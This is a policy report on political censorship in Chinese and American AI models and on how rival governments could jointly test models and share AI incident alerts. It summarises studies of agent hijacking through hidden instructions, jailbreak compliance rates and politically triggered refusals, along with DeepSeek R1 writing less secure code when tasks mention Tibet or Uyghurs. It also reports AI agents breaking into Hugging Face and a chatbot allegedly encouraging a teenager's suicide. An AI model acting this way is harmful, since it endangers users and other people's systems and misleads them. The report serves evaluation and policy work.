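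Naseh and colleagues instead filtered out harmful prompts by discarding any that at least one of three American models flagged as unsafe. From the rest, they kept about 10,000 that R1 censored. This removes most requests for weapons or cyberattacks, but it relies on American models to identify harm. If those models avoid a subject for political reasons, the method discards it as dangerous. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's *US AI Models Exhibit Censorship and Bias on Authoritarian Topics* (2026) gives some reason for concern, describing research in which leading American models often refused to criticise Xi Jinping but readily criticised leaders of democracies.

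The home-country pattern that Noels and colleagues found did not hold for every company. DeepSeek and Qwen refused more questions about Chinese figures than about others, and two Russian models most often refused questions about people born in Russia. Baidu's Wenxiaoyan seldom refused questions about Chinese figures but often left out things that most other models mentioned. Only nine Chinese figures met the study's threshold for counting omissions, so the Wenxiaoyan result is tentative.

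Small samples also make political refusals harder to identify. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, paired questions about subjects sensitive in China with questions about similar events elsewhere, such as Tiananmen with the 1970 shootings at Kent State University in Ohio. With eight pairs, Kimi K2 censored the Chinese version 88 percentage points more often. With 32 pairs, the difference was 9 points. Baidu's ERNIE went from censoring the Chinese version 50 points less often to censoring it 74 points more often. With only eight pairs, one changed answer moves the result by 12.5 points.

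In the larger test, 29 of the 38 models with usable results, including most of the leading Western models, had results on the two sets that were within 10 points of each other. Amazon's Nova was the main Western exception, with a gap of 38 points. These findings are consistent with the petition experiment, in which American models refused some requests about China, because answering a question about a protest is different from helping to organise one.

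### What shows up inside the model

Frank also found that Chinese models refused even neutral questions about Tiananmen, while Microsoft's Phi-4 refused only provocative wording, such as a statement that Xi is a dictator. A refusal that depends on the topic alone looks more like political control than one that depends on how hostile the user sounds.

With open models, researchers can also compare how the model represents political and harmful requests internally. A model turns each request into thousands of numbers. Frank averaged these numbers for politically sensitive questions and for neutral ones, and treated the difference between the two averages as a direction that marks political sensitivity. Frank found a direction for harmful requests in the same way. Researchers can then compare the two directions on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

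The score was close to 0 in models from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Microsoft and the Chinese company 01.AI. It reached 0.93 in the early stages of processing in a model from Zhipu, but only 0.16 when Frank used a broader set of political questions.

Most of these models seem to represent sensitive topics and dangerous requests differently, which suggests that developers could change one kind of refusal without changing the other. But the directions show what a model detects, not why it refuses. The model from 01.AI, for example, detects political topics but almost never refuses to discuss them. The models were also small, and nobody outside the companies can make this comparison with closed models.

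### Political control without a refusal

In the collection of about 10,000 prompts that R1 censored, only 2.7 percent of the responses were explicit refusals. The other 97.3 percent were stock answers that presented China or its official position favourably.

Developers may be moving further toward giving official answers instead of refusing. Frank tested several generations of Alibaba's Qwen on 16 sensitive questions in Chinese. A model from April 2025 refused a quarter of them. Two models from February 2026 refused almost none but received the highest possible score for repeating Party narratives. An evaluator who counted only refusals would have recorded this as an improvement. The sample is small and another AI model did the scoring, so the exact scores matter less than the change from refusals to official answers.

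False answers are harder to interpret. One Chinese model tested by Pan and Xu identified Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. The developer might have trained the model to avoid the subject, or Chinese censorship might have left too little about Liu in the training data. The user is misinformed in either case, but only the first would be a deliberate choice by the developer.

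American models can absorb official views without any order from a government. *'Multi-part case study on China's media'* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English. Models learn partly from Chinese state media, so a political slant does not prove that the developer wanted one. CAISI's count of Party narratives in Chinese models can identify slanted answers, but not the source of the slant.

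### When political control causes ordinary harm

Political training may also make a model worse at non-political tasks. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, it refused, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong. The evidence on computer code is more serious.

*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American security company CrowdStrike, describes tests on a downloaded copy of R1, without DeepSeek's external filters. CrowdStrike gave the model 50 programming tasks and changed only the organisation or place the code was for. When the task named neither, 19 percent of R1's programs had serious security flaws. When the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the share rose to 27.2 percent. CrowdStrike ran each task five times, so the increase was from about 48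 flawed programs out of 250 to about 68.

Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans, also led to less secure code. In a separate test, R1 built a website for Uyghurs that let anyone open the administrator's page and see users' data. Its website for a football fan club had much milder flaws.

R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong 45 percent of the time, while Western models almost always agreed. In some of these cases, R1's reasoning included a remark that the group was sensitive and then a detailed plan for the program, but its final answer was a refusal.

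CrowdStrike does not know why the code got worse. It considers deliberate sabotage unlikely and suggests a side effect of political training, in which the model learned negative associations with certain groups and then wrote worse code when they were mentioned. That explanation is plausible but unproven. CrowdStrike tried 121 combinations of organisation and place, and a few would look unusual by chance, so the pattern across Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong is better evidence than the Tibet figure alone. Another limitation is that an AI model judged the code, although it agreed with a human reviewer on 91 percent of a small sample. Other researchers should repeat the test, preferably on newer models.

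If the finding holds, it is a clear case of political content control causing the kind of harm that safety rules are meant to prevent. A flaw in an industrial control system can injure workers regardless of their political views. An evaluator can count such flaws without taking a side on Tibet's status, but would miss the problem if the security test never mentioned Tibet.

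## Can countries test models together without adopting each other's speech rules?

Countries can test models together without adopting each other's speech rules, and some already do. In July 2026 British and American testers jointly measured how well a Chinese model could carry out cyberattacks, and its political answers played no part in the results. A test that China and the United States would both trust is harder to build. It would need a shared set of questions about harms that both sides define the same way, and its results would need to stay separate from any test of political speech.

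### What American evaluators measure

CAISI's first report on Chinese models, in September 2025, covered both security and speech. According to NIST, the centre compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks).

One security test covered agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents running on the American models. In a simulated office, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole login details. In another test, which used a common jailbreak (wording meant to get around a model's safeguards), the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

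The report found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Party narratives as the American models. The count came from a set of "politically sensitive questions", according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). The rates were fairly low. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives DeepSeek V3.1's rate as 5 percent of English answers and 12 percent of Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3 percent for the American models.

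A Chinese engineer could repeat the hijacking test and would agree that a stolen password is a security failure. There is no such shared standard for the narrative count. NIST announced both findings together, under a quotation from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that "American AI dominates". That gave Chinese readers an easy reason to dismiss the security results along with the political ones.

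In December 2025 CAISI published a "CCP alignment score" for Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The score is the percentage of relevant Chinese Communist Party talking points that a model's answer agrees with, averaged over a set of questions. For example, a model that agrees with one of four talking points on one question (25 percent) and none on a second would score 12.5 percent across the two.

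Kimi K2 Thinking scored about 26 percent in Chinese, 7 percent in English and very little in Spanish and Arabic. The Chinese score could come from many answers that each repeated one talking point or from a few that repeated them all, so it does not mean that a quarter of the answers were propaganda. CAISI calls the results a measure of censorship, but the score measures agreement. A model that refused every question would presumably agree with nothing and look completely uncensored. The score also can't be used to show that Chinese models have become more political since the September report, because CAISI added questions and talking points in the meantime.

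The available evidence suggests that American officials chose the statements. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department and built some of its private benchmarks with universities and other federal agencies. In July 2025 Reuters saw a memo showing that Commerce and State Department officials were already putting standard lists of questions to Chinese models (carried in The Standard as *US scrutinizes Chinese AI for ideological bias memo shows*). The officials scored whether a model engaged with each question and how closely its answer followed Beijing's line, for example on disputed islands in the South China Sea. Reuters did not report who wrote the questions or whether CAISI later used them.

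Whether a model passes a test on a political question can depend on which government wrote the test. For example, China, Vietnam and the Philippines officially disagree about who owns which reefs in the South China Sea, so a model whose answers satisfy one government's examiner will fail another's.

CAISI's May 2026 report on DeepSeek V4 Pro included no political questions. It covered nine benchmarks in cyber skills, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics (CAISI, 2026). It also left out safeguards, so it shows what the model can do but not what it will refuse. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI brought back tests of hijacking and safeguards for a model from Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, but not the political questions.

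| Model | Published | Skills | Hijacking or safeguards | Political answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three DeepSeek models | September 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Yes | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | Yes | No | No |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kimi K3, with UK AISI | July 2026 | Cyber only | Cyber only | No |

This looks like progress towards separation, but CAISI has not presented it as a policy. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, complained to Lutnick that the missing results left "a critical gap" and asked whether the tests would resume. The tests may have continued without their results being published, since the AI Action Plan tells CAISI to publish such results only "as appropriate". CAISI has since been renamed CAISSI, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation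 and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still lists "malign foreign influence" among the things the centre assesses. The next report could easily include a political score again.

It is uncertain whether CAISI will keep publishing its evaluations. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) reported in June that officials had told CAISI to hold back its assessments while national security agencies set up a classified process. The GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 reports came out the following month, so the halt was not complete.

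### Joint tests that leave speech out

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is the clearest example of two governments testing only a shared harm. It describes two tests of Kimi K3, a later Moonshot model. One is ExploitBench, a public benchmark that measures whether a model can exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent and never reached the most serious stage, running arbitrary code on the target. The best models reached that stage on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

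In the other test, models attacked a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. It reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the strongest American models, and completed the attack in one of 10 attempts.

Britain and the United States disagree about online speech, but that didn't affect whether an attack worked. Because they are close allies, the exercise doesn't show that rivals would trust each other's results. The findings also have technical limits, since the simulated network had no defenders and the overall estimate of Kimi K3's cyber skill came from ExploitBench alone.

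Even a test this objective needs agreed settings. GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent on ExploitBench in the joint assessment, but 21.4 percent in CAISI's own report earlier that month. Chance or different settings could explain a gap of that size, but between two rival agencies it could lead to accusations of rigging.

The international network of institutes has tried to agree on such settings through joint testing exercises. Its ten founding members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In one exercise, led by Singapore, members tested two open models with more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, including English, French, Telugu and Kiswahili. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and resistance to jailbreaks. Safeguards worked better in some languages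 than in others, and AI judges sometimes disagreed with human reviewers. A later exercise tested agents for data leaks, fraud and cyberattacks.

None of those subjects involves criticism of a government. China does not belong to the network, but one of the ten languages was Mandarin. The network's members therefore have some experience writing harm questions in Chinese without Chinese officials, but less experience writing questions that those officials would accept.

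MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, offers a ready-made list of harms. Its AILuminate benchmark covers twelve:

- violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes and child sexual exploitation
- indiscriminate weapons, and suicide and self-harm
- hate, defamation, privacy and intellectual property
- sexual content, and specialised advice on subjects such as health and law

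The list would suit a common core fairly well because it has no entry for subversion or national image. Defamation would need a limit to exclude offenses like insulting the president, which is a crime in Turkey. Countries would also need to agree on examples of hate and sexual content.

MLCommons worked with Singapore's AI Verify Foundation on a Chinese version of its benchmark, which is still an early release. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* explains that the software sends prompts to a model, and other AI models judge the answers against a written standard. The model gets one of five grades, from "Poor" to "Excellent", for each hazard and another overall. A good grade means the model did at least as well as a group of existing models, which might all be unsafe. MLCommons also warns that each test is a single, artificial prompt, so the benchmark does not cover a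 user who keeps pressing a model over a long conversation.

### China's own benchmark

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the state-linked think tank that filed hazardous chemicals under "content security", runs the most regular Chinese safety tests. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a survey of Chinese institutions that do similar work to the British and American AI safety institutes, names CAICT as a promising partner for evaluations. CAICT's testing platform, Fangsheng, treats gender bias, violent content and "public order and morality" all as safety. The first two would fit a shared test, but "public order and morality" is a mixed category, and the survey cautions that Chinese state bodies may understand it differently from institutes in democracies.

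CAICT began the benchmark in April 2024 with an alliance of Chinese AI companies. Later rounds were often narrower, according to *Abandoned?*, an issue of Jeffrey Ding's Chinese translation newsletter, ChinAI. At the end of 2024, CAICT tested 16 models against attacks such as prompt injection, which resembles the hijacking in CAISI's tests. The early 2025 results covered only hallucinations.

In July 2025 CAICT assessed the safety of code from 15 models by DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. It rated two models as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable", ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) reports. American testers could repeat this assessment without dealing with Chinese political content. The same is not true of a test by CAICT and the Chinese company Ant Group, which found that 6 percent of DeepSeek R1's reasoning involved "sensitive categories".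 A foreign reader cannot tell from that figure whether the reasoning was about explosives or dissidents.

CAICT also reports most results without naming the companies, so outsiders cannot check its score for a model against their own. For its 2026 round, it invited companies to register for tests in June and July, after which it would issue certificates and publicise results. CAICT now studies frontier risks too. AI Safety in China reported that a CAICT study in November 2025 listed "alignment resistance" and AI self-awareness among them. Those subjects would be a better starting point for joint work with CAISI or UK AISI than a certificate that combines everything.

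### A common core with national modules

The common core would contain only questions that every participating country had approved. Each country could test anything else in its own national module. China could use its module to test for core socialist values, and the United States could use its own to count how often models repeat Chinese Communist Party narratives.

If any participant objected that a core question was political, the question would move to the module of whichever country wanted it. This veto would shrink the core, and a government could abuse it to protect a weak model. Requiring a written reason for each objection would make abuse easier to see.

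The core and each module need separate scores because a combined grade can hide a dangerous model. Suppose testers ask two invented models 500 core questions and 500 questions from one country's module:

| | Core answers that pass | Module answers that pass | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 490 (98%) | 410 (82%) | 900 (90%) |
| Model B | 410 (82%) | 490 (98%) | 900 (90%) |

Both models score 90 percent, the pass rate for sampled answers in China's GB/T 45654-2025. But Model B gave 90 dangerous answers and Model A gave 10, and most of Model A's failures might be honest answers about a banned book. A foreign hospital would have good reason to prefer Model A, but it couldn't tell that from the combined grade.

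Giving the core more weight doesn't solve the problem. If the core counted for 70 percent of the total, Model A would score 93.2 and Model B 86.8, which is the right order. But the countries would then have to negotiate how much a remark about a banned book should count relative to a recipe for nerve gas.

Like the pass mark in the Chinese standard, the core score can hide a danger. If the core had five subjects with 100 questions each, all 90 of Model B's failures might be about weapons. Testers should therefore publish a separate result for each harm, as MLCommons does, but leave out the overall grade that MLCommons adds.

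A model can also pass every question on a short test and still fail on similar ones. If it passes all of *n* randomly chosen questions, its true failure rate could be as high as about 3/*n* at the 95 percent confidence level, or about 3 percent for 100 questions. CAISI's private test of cyber safeguards has 30 malicious requests, so a model that refused them all could still comply with up to about one in ten similar requests.

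Before testing, participants would have to publish what counts as a failure, who judges it, and which version of the model they will use. CAISI did part of this for DeepSeek V4 Pro by committing to its benchmarks in advance, so that it could not choose them based on the results. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported, the model looked about as good as American models released two months earlier, but on CAISI's benchmarks it was about eight months behind.

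The criteria also have to cover safeguards. When CAISI evaluated GLM-5.2, it tested the American companies' models with their external filters off to measure what they could do, then with the filters on to see what the public versions would refuse. A shared core of tests needs both measurements. Results also depend on the type of request. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests but none of 10 tasks that involved building an exploit with no stated malicious purpose. A country that tested only openly malicious requests would call the model safe.

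National modules should follow the same publication rules. Anyone who reads an alignment score should be able to see the talking points behind it, and Chinese testers should likewise explain what they count as harm to the national image. Outsiders could then use the parts they found reasonable.

Political modules can be more even-handed if they cover subjects sensitive in each country, though they will probably never be neutral. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how far a model's answers differ from those of a group of other models, without judging which answers are true. It uses 100 questions on subjects sensitive in China and 100 on subjects sensitive in the United States. DeepSeek R1 stood out on the Chinese subjects, and no model stood out on the American ones. But most of the comparison models were Western, and the researchers acknowledge that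 Chinese ones could have given a different result. Someone still has to choose the comparison models, and that choice determines what counts as a normal answer.

CrowdStrike found that R1 wrote less secure code when a task mentioned Tibet or the Uyghurs. Tests for insecure code belong in the shared core, but Chinese officials would probably veto the questions that reveal this flaw. The United States could include those questions in its own module, score only the security flaws, and publish the method. The results would be evidence about an ordinary harm even if China refused to recognise them.

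### Dangerous questions can stay secret

Governments have good reasons not to share their most dangerous test questions. Detailed questions about pathogens could show a weapons maker which steps matter most, and questions about cyberattacks could reveal weaknesses that a government knows about but its rival does not.

A country can test another country's open models without giving the developer its test questions. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, so Z.ai never saw the private biology and cyber questions. A Chinese institute could do the same with an open American model. The two sides would have to agree only on the subjects, the scoring rules and the form of the results.

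Closed models are a bigger problem, because a Chinese institute would have to send its questions to a server that OpenAI or Anthropic controls. A trusted third country could host the test, or software could keep each side from seeing the other's material. According to NIST, CAISI has a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops such software, and NIST is starting a programme that gives researchers a "sequestered testbed environment" for evaluations. Neither project is for testing with China, and American companies would probably want much stronger assurances before letting a Chinese institute test their best models.

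Secret questions create a problem of trust, since a government could invent a bad result for a rival's model. Three precautions would make this harder:

1. Both sides also run a public benchmark such as ExploitBench. If their public results differ widely, neither should trust the other's private ones.
2. Before testing, each side publishes a digital fingerprint of its question file, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single word. It then cannot replace the questions after seeing the answers.
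3. Each side later releases old questions that are no longer dangerous, and the other side checks them against the fingerprint.

For the third step, each question would need its own fingerprint, so that releasing one did not expose the rest. Cyber questions are the easiest to retire, because a flaw is much less useful to attackers once users have installed the fix. Questions about pathogens may stay dangerous for decades, so the other side might never be able to check them, and the partners might have to settle for a description of the method. NIST has a draft guide to measuring "uplift", the extra help that an AI system gives, which is open for comment until February 2027. Two governments using a common method like this could run similar tests without exchanging any questions.

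### Testing in more than one language

Translation can change both the question and the model's behaviour. ChinAI translates one item in CAICT's benchmark as "Appeal for power", while the survey of Chinese institutions translates it as "appeals for rights". The Chinese words for "power" and "rights" are both pronounced *quanli* and differ only in the second character. A model that seeks power is a frontier risk, but one that argues for rights might be claiming them for itself or defending a user's. Testers could therefore agree on the English heading and still be looking for different things.

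Models also answer differently in different languages, as Kimi K2 Thinking's scores showed. CEPA, an American think tank, describes an audit that asked six models seven questions about the war in Ukraine. DeepSeek's English and Ukrainian answers were largely accurate, but several of its Russian answers supported Kremlin talking points or added misleading details. Seven questions are too few to measure the difference precisely, but they show that testing a model in English cannot replace testing it in Russian.

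The problem is smaller for parts of the core, such as exploits, which either run or fail whatever language the instructions were in. Language matters much more for fraud and encouragement to suicide, where the harm lies in the words and a literal translation may not work. A scammer who claims to be from the American tax service would puzzle most people in Chengdu, but one who claims to be from the Chinese police would frighten many of them. Native speakers should write each version from the same description of the harm, and bilingual reviewers from both countries should check that the versions are equally dangerous.

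Testers can estimate how much of a score gap between languages comes from the questions by comparing several models. Suppose four models each take the fraud test in English and in Chinese. Three of them score 2 points lower in Chinese, and the fourth scores 20 points lower. The Chinese questions are probably a little harder, which would explain about 2 points of the fourth model's drop. The other 18 probably reflect a weakness in that model. The estimate is better if the comparison models come from both countries, since models with similar training may share a weakness.

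The results should include a separate score for each harm in each language. An average across languages would mislead in the same way as the combined grade. A model that is safe in English and dangerous in Chinese would look mediocre in both, which would understate the risk to people who use it in Chinese.

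## Can countries agree on what counts as an AI incident?

Countries could probably agree that an AI system breaking into a hospital's computers or cutting off a city's power counts as an incident. They disagree much more about speech. Chinese rules also treat the spread of banned content as an incident, and one Chinese grading scheme bases severity partly on the number of shares and views. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to warn each other of AI incidents, but neither government has published a definition of one.

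### Definitions based on harm

The OECD's definition, published in 2024, covers events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these harms:

- injury or damage to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

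A "hazard" is an event that could plausibly lead to one of these harms. In February 2025 the OECD added a common reporting framework, a voluntary form with 29 criteria, such as the type and severity of harm. Countries can adapt it to their own laws. Chinese and American officials could therefore use the same form while disagreeing about which events to report.

The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" more narrowly. The definition covers death or serious harm to health, "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU law on fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. It leaves out harm to communities, which makes it easier for countries to agree on, because a government could stretch "harm to communities" to cover unrest after a critical article.

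The entry on rights creates the opposite problem. A chatbot that hides a massacre from its users arguably violates their right to information, so a European official could record Chinese censorship as an AI incident, which Beijing would not accept. A definition that rival states could share would have to leave out the rights entry, even though that entry also covers harms such as a biased system denying people benefits.

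The EU's reporting duties depend on the system. Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to report incidents to the authorities of the country where they happened. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report them to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The code of practice for these models sets deadlines of two days for serious disruption of infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

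### China also counts content

China's 2017 national emergency plan for cybersecurity incidents has a category for "information content security incidents". It includes spreading illegal information, inciting rallies and marches, and "hyping" sensitive issues in ways that endanger national security, social stability or the public interest. However, the plan leaves the response to these incidents to a separate plan. Chinese officials have therefore already separated the handling of political content from the handling of network disruptions, even though they classify both as cybersecurity incidents.

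The Cyberspace Administration's measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since 1 November 2025, apply to events that damage networks, data or the services that run on them. The measures set four grades of severity, and operators must report anything above the lowest. Operators of critical infrastructure must report within one hour, while most other companies have four hours to tell the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration.

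The agency's grading guide takes account of how widely "illegal and harmful information" spreads after someone hacks an important website or platform. In the draft that the agency published in December 2023, reaching any one of these figures was enough for the grade:

| Grade | Shares of illegal content | Views of illegal content | Time on a homepage | People whose data leaked | Direct losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
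| Particularly major | 100,000 | 1 million | 6 hours | 100 million | 100 million yuan |
| Major | 10,000 | 100,000 | 2 hours | 10 million | 20 million yuan |
| Relatively major | 1,000 | 10,000 | 30 minutes | 1 million | 5 million yuan |

By these figures, 1,000 shares of a banned slogan are as serious as a leak of a million people's personal data. Reach matters for a false evacuation order, but the draft counts it the same way for a call for elections or a casino advertisement.

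In China, a chatbot's banned answer can be reportable even without a cyberattack. Article 14 of the country's 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI requires a provider that finds illegal content to stop generating it, correct the model and report to the authorities. The article sets no minimum number of viewers. On 22 September 2025, TC260 released a standard on emergency response for generative AI services. It covers risks including cyberattacks and AI-generated misinformation, but Trivium China's *TC260 releases genAI content control standard* (2025) classes it mainly as a tool for controlling content.

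### Three events under three sets of rules

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face. Under the OECD's definition, the break-in was an incident if it harmed somebody's property or rights, and otherwise a hazard. A European regulator would expect the developer to report the breach if it was serious. China's measures require the operator of the damaged network to report, so a company whose agent attacked somebody else's network might not have to.

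The victim of an AI incident usually notices the damage first, but may not know that an AI agent caused it, let alone whose agent it was. The developer has the logs, so a government that hears only from victims will often be unable to warn other countries about models made by its own companies.

**A chatbot is linked to a user's self-harm.** The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI denied responsibility. In such cases people disagree more about the cause than about the definition of an incident. The OECD and EU definitions both include indirect harm, and Article 73 requires a report if there is a reasonable likelihood of a link. But Article 73 applies to high-risk systems, and an ordinary chatbot usually isn't one. The duty to report would normally come from Article 55, which covers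 only the most capable models.

China's cybersecurity measures hardly apply to this case because no network is damaged, though the provider would have to report the chatbot's words if they were illegal. In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration proposed rules for chatbots that imitate human companions. The rules would require a person to take over when a user threatens suicide and to notify a guardian or emergency contact. That may well help the user more than a report to a regulator would, but it gives other countries nothing to learn from.

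**A model spreads banned political speech.** Suppose a chatbot writes an essay calling for multi-party elections in China, and people share it 100,000 times. The essay counts as an incident under the OECD or EU definition only if it leads to one of the listed harms. In China, the provider has to report it no matter how few people have read it.

The table adds the US-China channel, as American officials have described it.

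| Event | OECD definition | EU rules | Chinese rules | US-China channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent breaks into outside systems | Incident or hazard; no duty to report | Developer tells the AI Office, within 5 days under the code, if the breach is serious | Victim tells the authorities within 1 or 4 hours, if the damage is above the lowest grade | Probably, if it is serious and affects the other country |
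| Chatbot linked to self-harm | Incident; no duty to report | Developer of a highly capable model tells the AI Office, within 10 days of learning of a death or 15 for serious injury | Provider tells the authorities if the chatbot's words were illegal | Probably not |
| Model spreads banned political speech | Not by itself | Not by itself | Provider tells the authorities | Probably not, but no published rule excludes it |

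Only the break-in, of the three incidents, looks suitable for a warning between rival countries. Self-harm is just as easy to define, but an official in Beijing can do little about a death in California unless the same chatbot is available in China.

### What the United States and China agreed

On 20 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a notification system to China, limited to AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to Lim and Kok (2026) in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Bessent did not explain how the system would work. As of the next day, China had not said whether it accepted the proposal, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.

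The agreement that followed is broader, at least on paper. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, the two governments' statements both promise "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents, though they use different names for the technology. Neither government's wording limits the channel to serious incidents, national security or effects across a border. Stan (2026) pointed out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not define an incident.

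The Chinese text uses the word *shijian* (事件) for "incident", as does the 2017 emergency plan in its category for banned content. This is the ordinary Chinese word, so its use does not suggest that Beijing plans to raise speech as an incident, though nothing in the agreed sentence would prevent Beijing from doing so.

On 10 November, Bessent returned to the narrower idea in a speech in New York. He described a direct channel for either country to promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its own models, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). He also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command.

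China has not publicly confirmed these limits. EconoTimes noted that China's September summary did not mention the testing and oversight work that Bessent described. Xinhua's account of the speech, Shi and Liu's *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (2026), mentioned the dialogue but left out the channel. When a reporter asked in September whether the arrangement reflected the narrower American approach, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that the United Nations should be the main forum for governing AI and that China was willing to keep talking to the United States, according to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026) ("Chinese Foreign Ministry on the China-US AI dialogue mechanism").

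The US and Chinese leaders do not seem to have settled what counts as an AI incident when they met on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on "minimum guardrails" but did not list any. According to the article, Trump said they had discussed superintelligence but not how to define it.

### Who decides, who answers and what happens next

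The hardest open question is who decides that an event is serious enough to report. Wang Zhiyuan (2026), in *中美AI具体谈了什么？* ("What exactly did China and the US discuss on AI?"), argues that China fears the other side could use the telephone line as leverage if it alone set the threshold. This worry is reasonable, because if American officials could declare any failure of a Chinese model a serious threat and demand an explanation, the line would become a way to inspect Chinese companies. But Wang goes too far in suggesting that China had not accepted the line at all, since the official text quoted in the same article commits both countries to setting it up.

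Letting the sender decide has the opposite weakness, because governments dislike reporting their own failures. Wang retells a CNN report about American intelligence analysts who used a chatbot in spring 2026 to study a Chinese cargo ship. The chatbot wrongly reported that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. American forces had begun an operation to board the ship when a senior analyst noticed the mistake. The Pentagon declined to comment. The failure was dangerous, affected another country and had nothing to do with censorship, yet the Pentagon seems very unlikely to report it to Beijing voluntarily.

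A list of events agreed in advance would reduce both problems. Each side would have to report the events on it, and either could ask about a suspected event, though the other would not have to answer. An embarrassed government could still hide a listed event, but if this later came out, it could not claim to have misunderstood the rules.

Nobody has said publicly who would staff the line. Bessent has led for the United States, and his counterpart in the September talks was He Lifeng, the vice-premier in charge of economic policy. Economic officials can negotiate an agreement, but the line needs someone on call at night who can read a server log. China's national computer emergency response centre would be an obvious choice, since it already handles cyberattacks. But it comes under the Cyberspace Administration, so the same agency would be responsible for both the warning line and online censorship.

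The staff would also depend on companies. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the plan left them out. According to Wang, the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were active from 8 to 13 July. A developer that discovered such an attack on the first day and took the full five days the European code allows could report it just as it ended. For the channel to be of much use, both governments would need their own developers to report within hours.

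The last gap is what each side should do after an alert. Christopher LaRoche warns in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, as summarised by EconoTimes, that without a shared understanding of how to respond, one country could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Suppose a Chinese company loses control of an agent and it enters the network of an American power company. If Beijing told the Americans that the agent was acting without orders and gave them the addresses it was using, that would help them block it, but they would have to decide whether to believe the message. The two sides could agree in advance that the sender will preserve the logs and that an alert is not an admission of legal guilt.

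### A poor record with hotlines

Earlier communication lines between the United States and China have often failed when most needed. Lim and Kok recall that US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. American diplomats had similar trouble in April 2001, after a US spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary.

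The main problem in these cases was getting officials to answer, not the equipment. During a crisis, Chinese officials may wait for instructions from the leadership, and taking a call can look like accepting the other side's version of events. The two governments also agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), so both evidently think the existing arrangements need improving.

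Unlike a call between ministers, an AI alert can work even if nobody wants to talk. A technician can send a written warning with the addresses of the attacking servers, and a technician on the other side can act on it without conceding anything. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the mechanism does not require strategic trust, only recognition that both countries are vulnerable. That is probably true of sending a warning, but acting on one still takes some trust, because a false alert could trick the other side into shutting down a healthy system. Regular test messages would at least show whether anyone answers.

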